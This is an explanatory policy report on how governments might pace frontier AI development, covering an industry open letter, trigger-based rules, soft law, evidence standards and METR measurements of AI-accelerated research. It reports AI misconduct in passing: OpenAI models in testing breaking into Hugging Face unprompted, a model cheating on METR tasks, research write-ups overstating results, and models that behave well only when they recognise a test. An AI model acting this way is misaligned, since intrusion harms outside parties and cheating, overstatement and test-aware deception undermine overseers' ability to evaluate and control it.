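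SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signers of the letter on the first day. A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that 267 of them stayed anonymous. The total had reached 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about the letter on 2 August. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes a tally, based on rough staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's had signed. Senior people signed at a much higher rate. Dean Ball, who had criticised proposals to ban superintelligence and now works at OpenAI, also signed, saying that having no plan for a slowdown would be negligent.

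OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The letter was therefore more a request from much of the industry than a staff rebellion. Anthropic had gone further on 4 June, when it became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, Axios reported. At the same time, it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code and warned that AI might be getting close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

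The letter's main argument for government help is that each company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a company would rather keep racing even if it knew its rivals had stopped, so only penalties could sustain a slowdown. But if the signers mean what they wrote, their companies might willingly slow down once they could be sure the others had, and reliable inspection would be most of what was needed. Some companies are probably in the first situation and some in the second. thezvi noted that SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, was conspicuously missing from the list of signers. Antitrust law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to limit development may be breaking it. Winter and Bullock want the government to state clearly which kinds of safety cooperation are legal.

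The letter lists no tools and gives little evidence. IFP examined its claims and found empirical support for rapid progress towards automated AI research, but mainly qualitative arguments that this would be dangerous or that pacing would help. It still thought preparation worthwhile and proposed 23 measures, including at least $84 million a year for CAISI, a data centre built so that outsiders can verify what it is doing, and joint work with China on guidelines. IFP chose measures that would cost little or bring other benefits even if the danger never appeared. Much of the *Radical Optionality* programme would also meet that standard.

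Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was much too mild. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of killing everyone, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin by praising its benefits for commuters. This is a fair criticism of the letter's wording but a weaker objection to its request, because a government that wanted to enforce a halt would need most of the same tools.

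### Preparing for a crisis

A government can also prepare for an incident that no trigger covers by having legislators draft emergency bills while there is no rush. Agreement may also be easier before an incident, when nobody knows which company it will embarrass, than afterward, when each side stands to gain from a particular account of what happened.

Incident reporting would help people find the cause of an incident sooner. Hugging Face detected and contained the July intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, so for those days each company had only part of the explanation. If both had had to report promptly to the same agency, someone there might have put the parts together. An investigation body with a right to see both companies' records would help more, and would be the natural remedy for the confusion in Elmore's imagined hospital disaster. Winter and Bullock add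 that government agencies need to be using secure channels for sharing sensitive information with each other before an emergency, because they cannot set these up at short notice.

Officials can also rehearse. RAND has run hundreds of simulations of AI crises, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. In the exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants face an acute security crisis that is also a sign of a larger change to come, and discuss it with someone playing the National Security Advisor. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 later games about severe economic disruption and collects the capabilities and playbooks that participants thought the country would need beforehand. Such games are good at exposing missing plans and unclear responsibilities, but they are poor evidence that a plan would work, because the participants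 and designers share many of the same guesses about how AI would behave.

Without a prepared response, governments may improvise one. IFP worries that frightened politicians would adopt blunt measures such as a ban on new data centres, which would also hold back useful work. In the two months before the letter, the Trump administration had already restricted several frontier models with few published rules. Two of Anthropic's models were unavailable for several weeks, Nolan reported, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. Companies that oppose trigger-based rules because they want to be left alone may therefore be wrong to assume that the alternative is no restrictions.

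### Where trigger-based rules can fail

A threshold that looks sensible two years ahead becomes very expensive to enforce once a valuable product crosses it, and the people who can move it will be under pressure to do so. The usual solution is to give the decision to someone independent and make the response automatic. This helps, but it conflicts with Winter and Bullock's advice to let an agency update definitions quickly, because an agency that can correct an obsolete threshold within weeks can raise an inconvenient one just as quickly. A partial remedy would be to let the agency tighten a threshold quickly, but require a public hearing and an outside opinion before it loosens one.

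People can also disagree about whether the evidence has arrived. Amodei had once held that much stronger action should wait for clearer signs of imminent, concrete danger. About six weeks after signing a letter that asked only for the option to slow down, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, concluded that the industry must now slow down. No public threshold existed for making that decision. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that AI companies should not be setting the pace, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This objection can hold even if Amodei is sincere, since a slowdown could easily suit the leading company. The dispute is a good argument for writing the trigger into law.

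Officials with the legal power to halt a company may hesitate to use it if the company employs thousands of people and supports the stock market, especially if the evidence is a test score and nobody has been hurt. Winter and Bullock discuss the opposite fear, that regulators with such powers will look for reasons to use them, and answer that elected politicians should oversee them closely. That oversight may restrain an overeager regulator, but it could make a timid one more hesitant. A rule could address both fears by imposing a restriction automatically and ending it after, say, 90 days unless the legislature voted to extend it. Nobody would then need unusual courage to start a restriction, and politicians would have to defend keeping it in place.

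The hardest problem is a dangerous capability that the tests miss. AI Futures Project itself calls its measures imperfect proxies for risk. Evaluators can leave a margin for error, use private tests and examine internal models, and incidents as well as scores can trigger a rule. These precautions deal fairly well with a model that is more capable than its scores suggest, but they are much less useful against one that behaves well because it recognises a test. A Google DeepMind employee who signed the July letter wrote of AI systems, "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters." For that kind of danger, the trigger might not be met until after the point of no return, even if a government had prepared everything else.

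## The case for letting experience set the pace of regulation

A ban and a trigger-based rule both require officials to judge a danger before it has done much harm. Supporters of the third position doubt that officials can do this well, and would mostly write rules after problems appear. Some supporters are researchers who expect AI to change society slowly enough for governments to learn as they go. Others are lawyers who prefer codes and standards to statutes, which take longer to revise. American officials mostly worry that strict rules would let China catch up, an argument the researchers find unconvincing.

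### AI as a normal technology

The fullest statement of the first view is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, not that it is unimportant.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate several steps in the spread of a technology. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people then change how they work to use them. New methods may arrive suddenly, but the later steps are slow, and in their view most of AI's benefits and risks come from those steps. Electricity, for example, did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factories gained much from it only after their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained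 workers.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. A tool that the health software company Epic built to predict sepsis illustrates one reason for such caution. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which could not be known when a prediction would have been useful.

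If AI follows this pattern, governance lag matters less than it seems. A law that takes five years to write is not late if the technology takes twenty to reach the places where it could do serious damage. Regulators can also act after a failure. They introduced new curbs on trading after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices to which automated trading probably contributed.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that safety concerns will keep AI out of dangerous places until the law is ready. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding, now old, that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They also acknowledged that very rapid adoption could leave regulators unable to intervene until it was too late, and wrote in 2025 that they had not yet seen this happen in consequential tasks. By December 2026, Pendleton, Levite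 and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, were warning that AI was rapidly becoming integral to American critical infrastructure, and that adoption was outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. Their warning weakens the assumption, though it does not refute the whole argument.

### The missing quadrant

Narayanan and Kapoor have since founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani, another AI policy researcher. Its opening statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), sorts opinions by whether people take seriously AI's potential to transform society and whether they take seriously the obstacles between a new capability and its effects. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously. Surprisingly, so do some of the industry's strongest critics, who try to keep society safe mainly by slowing AI capabilities. Others take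 only the obstacles seriously and defend existing institutions as they are.

Kapoor and colleagues expect institutions to change slowly, but they also want serious reform. In medicine, for example, they accept that AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They would start from that delay and ask how to make drug testing faster.

They also expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take AI-assisted research seriously enough to test for it. In their first trials, AI systems produced papers that expert reviewers rejected. They plan to repeat the trials with newer models to get early warnings. This puts them closer to supporters of trigger-based rules than the label "normal technology" suggests.

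### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience instead of restrictions on AI development. Resilience means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. They take the idea partly from Marchant and a co-author, who argued that it suits technologies whose risks are hard to establish before people use them. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that institutions will have to react nimbly to effects nobody could foresee, instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction".

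For example, a criminal can use an AI model to write a persuasive email, and the model cannot distinguish a request for marketing from one for fraud. Restricting the model would either block honest users or fail to stop the criminal. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work better, and they also work against fraudulent emails written by people. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that the law should regulate how models are used. The same model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and help screen job applicants. These uses share mostly technical features, such as the compute that went into the model, which are a poor guide to the harm each use might do.

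Many of the measures that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend are also in Winter and Bullock's programme, including protection for whistleblowers, incident reporting and more technical expertise in government. The sharper disagreement is over what Narayanan and Kapoor call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). They argue that these policies would concentrate AI in a few companies, so that a flaw in one model could affect every product built on it, and would deny defenders the tools they need to find weaknesses before attackers do. They also expect enforcement to become less practical as training gets cheaper. Miotti concludes from the same trend that governments must impose a ban while they still can. The two conclusions are partly compatible, since control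 might be possible now and impossible later. Whether a few years of control would justify the drawbacks depends mainly on whether the danger would arrive in that time.

Early rules may also write the wrong categories into law. If a statute classifies all AI in insurance or hiring as high-risk, it covers software that reads scanned forms as well as software that decides whom to reject. Narayanan and Kapoor use such cases to argue for careful drafting, and they call the choice between regulation and innovation a false one. For example, a 2000 US law that made electronic signatures valid helped online commerce grow, and use of small drones rose rapidly after aviation regulators set clear rules for them in 2016.

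### Soft law

Governments and industries can also guide behaviour through soft law, which consists of measures that courts cannot directly enforce, such as guidelines, codes of conduct and private technical standards. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant defends soft law because people can adopt it sooner than a statute, try it out, drop what fails, and apply it across borders. Marchant remembers people insisting around 2006 that only hard law could govern nanotechnology, but fifteen years later the United States still had no law specific to it.

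Soft law can have force when someone else has a reason to enforce it. Leading journals refuse to publish stem cell research unless the scientists show that they followed agreed standards, and most scientists need to publish in those journals. Courts may hold a company liable for ignoring principles that its industry has accepted, and insurers may refuse to cover the company. A government can also issue guidelines with the implied threat of stricter rules, as more than a dozen had done for self-driving cars by 2021.

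Marchant's own data suggest that such enforcement is uncommon. He and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two thirds had no public mechanism to ensure they would deliver what they promised. He also thinks AI is a hard case, because guidelines work best when companies benefit from following them, and some AI guidelines would reduce companies' profits.

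Frontier companies' safety policies also began as soft law. Companies adopted them quickly, but the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face exposed the same lack of outside enforcement.

### Innovation and rivalry with China

American officials who oppose strict rules usually cite competition with China first. Sriram Krishnan, a departing White House adviser, said in July 2026 that the administration would not create an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. *Trump rejects 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reports that he preferred voluntary oversight and argued that heavy regulation could slow innovation and weaken the American lead. Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that President Trump also puts winning first, though he accepts a need for some regulation. David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", estimates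 that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China, according to Moriarty (2026) in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*.

A three-month safety review before each release would use up between a third and a half of a six-to-nine-month lead over China. The loss would stay at three months if developers could keep working during the review, but it would grow with each generation if they had to wait for approval before building the next model. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies wait nine months before using a new model for AI research, which could use up the whole lead. Supporters of a halt don't really dispute this, which is why they want it to bind China as well.

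So this is a strong argument against long delays that only one country imposes, but a very weak one against rules that take almost no time to follow, such as reporting test results or protecting whistleblowers. Officials weaken their case by treating all regulation alike.

It also assumes that China would keep its pace while the United States slowed down. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) describes an analysis that disputes this on the grounds that China's advances are closely tied to American progress. If Chinese developers learn much of what they know from American methods and products, slower American progress would slow them too, and the American lead would shrink by less than the length of the delay. China's government may not want an unrestrained race either. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's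 position with Xi Jinping's.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that rivalry gives countries any reason to neglect safety, because when a company or hospital uses AI carelessly, most of the harm falls on the country that allowed it. They compare civilian AI to nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but there was no similar race to build power stations, and public fear of accidents held the industry back in many places. This is a good reply to concerns about accidents with civilian products, but their analysis leaves out military AI, where the argument from rivalry is strongest.

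In 2024, Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a more careful case for innovation that does not mention China. He wrote that governments should depart from existing regulation only after they understand AI's marginal risks, meaning the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems. Laws against fraud and hacking would still apply to people who used AI, and Congress could add new ones once someone showed a gap in them. Casado has a financial interest in light regulation, but his proposal still deserves to be judged on its merits. It leaves open who would measure the marginal risks and what would happen if AI companies held most of the evidence.

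### How much evidence is enough

Calls for "evidence-based" AI policy multiplied during the 2024 fight over California's SB 1047. Transformer observed at the time that many of the people making these calls were sceptical of catastrophic risk, and that the implied message was that policymakers should wait for more evidence before acting on such risks.

Seventeen scholars, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), made the most considered version of this case in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They wrote that "highly committal" measures should require strong evidence of risk, because a major law passed without understanding the risks may do more harm than good. They also called for much more research and for early-warning systems that combine laboratory tests with monitoring of real use, and they suggested a registry of capable models. Their most useful idea was a blueprint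 that would match conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. This would let people who disagreed about whether a danger would arise agree in advance on what to do if it did.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of evidence can prevent people from ever collecting the evidence. Companies know the most about their systems and often have reasons not to share what they know. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because the documents could be used against them in court. Past success can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew safely nine times before it exploded, and those flights helped engineers discount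 safety warnings.

Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to hurry with process rules, since these produce the missing information at low cost. They list fifteen goals of this kind, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the fifteen, and the United States had fully adopted only one, the creation of a government AI institute.

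They also point out that industries have long used demands for proof to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, came to regret his part in such a campaign and wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". They complain, too, that five of the seventeen scholars had company ties that the 2024 statement did not disclose. Disclosure would have been better, but the ties do not show that the argument is wrong. The comparison with tobacco is also imperfect, because there was already strong evidence by 1965 that smoking caused cancer, whereas the evidence that AI could escape human control is much weaker. The tobacco case shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but it does not show that the demand is unreasonable here.

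The two sides have moved closer than this exchange suggests. In 2025, Bommasani and many of the same scholars argued that policy should speed up the production of evidence, for example by encouraging tests before release and protecting outside researchers from legal action. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence alongside observed harm, and stresses the importance of acting in early policy windows. Few participants now defend waiting without trying to find out more. They still disagree about how much evidence would justify a substantive rule and whether a forecast could ever be enough.

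### Sudden or irreversible harm

Regulating by experience works best when early harms are small and people can trace them to their cause. After a car crash, for example, investigators can usually tell whether the car was at fault. The approach can fail even when harms develop gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that it has worked badly for social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the companies caused and regulators have been slow to act.

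If a harm is irreversible, the first experience of it may come too late to help. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developers' intentions with disastrous results, is a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They give the example of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements soon resolved the uncertainty. They also reject the probabilities others attach to AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from.

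This is a fair criticism of the numbers, but the asteroid is an awkward example. Astronomers knew the date of the possible impact and could expect to learn years beforehand whether it would happen. Nobody knows whether research on AI would resolve the uncertainty before the point of no return. And a government that declines to estimate the risk must still choose a policy, and any policy will suit some levels of risk better than others.

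Narayanan and Kapoor's second answer is that organisations do not hand important decisions to untested systems. A robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly would be withdrawn long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This argument works well for systems that are clumsy or take orders too literally, but it is less reassuring about a system that behaves well in trials because it has recognised that it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, and note that defenders can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to help detect it.

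Their third answer is that the same defences that protect society from criminals would also limit the damage from a misaligned AI. The breach at Hugging Face gives some support to both sides. OpenAI's models broke in while still in testing, without anyone having given them access, so in this case the risk came from development rather than adoption. But Hugging Face contained the intrusion without OpenAI's help, which is how resilience should work.

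Whether that would hold for far more capable systems depends on another assumption in *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI will not become meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. Defenders can keep up if this is right, but if it is wrong, hardened computer networks and good incident reports may not be enough, and the gradual approach has no obvious fallback. In his slides for a World Bank conference, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan writes of preparations for catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track".

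Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that AI may develop differently from what they expect, and they advise policymakers to improve their readiness to change course if it does. This requires substantial preparation. A government that had spent years waiting for experience would respond as slowly as the unprepared one in the earlier example unless it had also drafted the laws, hired the staff and decided what evidence would lead it to change course.

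## How fast AI is improving and whether AI-assisted research speeds it up

Governments need time to learn from experience, and how much they have depends on how fast AI improves. In the earlier invented example, a prepared government had five months to spare, but it missed its deadline when AI-assisted research brought the point of no return six months closer. Measurements from late 2026 leave little doubt that AI is improving very quickly at tasks whose results a computer can check. It is harder to tell whether AI already speeds up its own development, because the best evidence comes from a single company, which has kept most of it secret.

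### Compute

Chip sales are an early and fairly objective sign of how fast the AI industry is growing. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when companies were rushing to buy Nvidia's H100 chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, quarterly additions grew about sixfold, doubling in less than five months. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence for that isn't statistically significant, and the figures end before Nvidia recorded any sales of its next generation of chips.

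Some kinds of capacity have grown faster. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and larger sites can be used to train more capable models. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026) estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. Epoch AI expects this growth to slow.

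Chip sales are only a rough guide to AI progress. Developers divide their compute between research and serving customers, and outsiders mostly have to guess the proportions. Better algorithms also let developers train equally capable models on fewer chips, so AI can improve much faster than the chip supply grows.

### The length of task AI can complete

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures ability by how long a task a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the task takes a person:

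chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ h)^k)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model has an even chance of success, and k determines how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. Task length is measured by how long people take, and models usually finish much sooner, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that a model works unattended for 12 hours.

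Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists recent results from METR's data file. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

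Since 2023 the 50% horizon has doubled about every 129 days, a little over four months. The earlier trigger example used the older figure of seven months. At the newer rate, a government that needs seven months to respond to a danger that begins at 400-hour tasks would have to start when the horizon reaches about 127 hours instead of 200.

The growth rate is more certain than any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human working times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current rate, horizons take about five months to grow by that factor, which is as long as the prepared government's entire margin in the earlier example.

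*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that, for AI, a task that takes a person 30 minutes is barely harder than one that takes 2 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models passed through most of this easier range during 2024, so the growth rate since 2023 may overstate how fast they improve at longer tasks.

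METR's test is also becoming less reliable as models improve. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Some models also cheat on the tasks. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

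*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November 2026, reports results for a wider set of tasks, some of them far longer and some open-ended. Newsroom America summarises it in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models are probably weaker at such tasks because developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. This works well when a computer can check the result, such as a program or a proof, but much less well when nobody can tell for months whether a research direction was a good choice.

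### Rebuilding whole programs

MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, tests models on programming tasks that would take people weeks. A model can run an existing program but cannot see its source code or use the web, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. Clark reports in *Import AI 466* that models reproduced 17 of the 25 programs perfectly at least once and scored over 99% on four others. Claude Opus 4.7 finished one program in 14 hours at a cost of $251, a job that Epoch AI and METR think would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could manage only simple programs such as a calendar tool.

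These results are impressive, but the task is very favourable because the model can compare its copy with the original at any time to find what remains to be fixed. Researchers rarely have a finished answer to check their work against.

### The feedback loop

AI-assisted research could accelerate AI progress. A developer uses its newest model to write code and run experiments, which helps it build a better model sooner, and that model then helps with the next one. Progress accelerates only if the extra help outweighs the growing difficulty of the research problems.

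Suppose the first generation of models takes 12 months to develop and each generation cuts the time needed for the next by 20%. The second then takes 9.6 months, the third 7.7 and the eighth 2.5, so eight generations take about four years instead of eight. But if problems become harder just fast enough to cancel out AI's help, every generation still takes 12 months, even when AI does most of the work.

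Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of progress would require a much larger boost to researchers. Say that half of normal progress comes from larger training runs and half from better algorithms. To double the total without buying chips any faster, researchers have to improve algorithms three times as fast, because the chips still contribute only their original half. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple economic formula in which labour and compute matter equally:

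rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × compute for experiments)

Tripling the rate with the same compute therefore takes nine times the labour. Cotra is unsure about the first step and puts the required boost at between four and nine times. The boost has to keep growing, because researchers who find ideas faster also use up the easy ones sooner. She roughly estimates that the boost needed today is ten times, as if every researcher had ten days to work in each calendar day.

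Compute is the most obvious limit on the loop. If labour counted for only a third in the formula and compute for two thirds, tripling the rate with compute fixed would take 27 times the labour. Chip supply depends on factories that take years to build, however good the code is. Poor research judgement is another limit, since a model that efficiently runs a badly chosen experiment still wastes compute. The strength of these limits is uncertain, and Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI think the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

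### Inside Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the most direct attempt to measure how much AI-assisted research speeds up AI progress. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They took no payment, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

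The main public evidence on whether AI progress is accelerating is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of the apparent acceleration a measurement error, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

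METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes probably helped to start it in late 2025. The reasons for that guess are not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted that analysis too. Even with full access, METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

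The finding still deserves a good deal of weight. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it probably did not read one into the data. The data from published models alone can reasonably be read as a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, followed by growth at the old rate. The continuing acceleration appears only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased internal models, so a government that tests only public models could miss it.

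Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about twelve times as productive, close to Cotra's estimate of ten. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because METR's past research showed that people estimate such productivity gains badly. In May, METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and criticised its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

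In a randomised pilot reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is the gain from a newer model over an older one, so the gain over having no AI could be much larger. The pilot also covered only one task, with an easily measured result.

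Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to it, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" it. As with OpenAI's policy after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic itself decides whether it has met its threshold.

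### Tests of original research

A model can be very useful to a researcher without having good research ideas of its own. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and the models had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method and did not fully solve the task.

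Kirgis and colleagues tested more of the research process in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), the trial behind the rejected papers mentioned earlier. They took the central questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not made public. One question was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question with ample resources, and the original authors then graded its papers as they would conference submissions.

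The authors gave one paper a 2 ("reject") and the other a 1 ("strong reject"). They saw no new contribution in either paper and found the writing impenetrable. According to Clark, in *Import AI 467*, the agent solved the engineering problems but committed early to a narrow approach, failed to act on feedback, and found it hard to abandon ideas that weren't working. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a write-up of the two cases, argues that the benchmarks behind much of the talk of imminent self-improvement cover only narrow tasks that are easy to verify.

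Two papers are a small sample, and authors might harshly judge an approach unlike their own. Both experiments also tested models working alone, whereas in companies people still choose the direction. Clark mentions an Anthropic project in which agents researching how to supervise AI made little progress until a human suggested good directions. The experiments are therefore good evidence against the claim that AI could already replace researchers, but they hardly conflict with METR's estimate, which concerns researchers and AI working together.

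AI models also fall short on more ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. The agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models).

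Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such internal figures with forecasts based on benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark trend implies that agents can complete tasks 33 times as long as those OpenAI's agents complete in practice, and 41 times as long as those Google's complete. Some gap is natural, because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and its human completion times come from outsiders new to the project. If the gap stayed at 33 times, AI would reach each task length in real work about 21 months after reaching it on the benchmark. But Naam finds that the gap widened between June and October 2026. If that continues, benchmark trends will become a steadily worse guide to how soon AI can do research.

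### Code and mathematics

AI now writes most of the code at some leading companies. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code. A month earlier, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 455* that the vast majority of people he met at frontier companies coded entirely through AI. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

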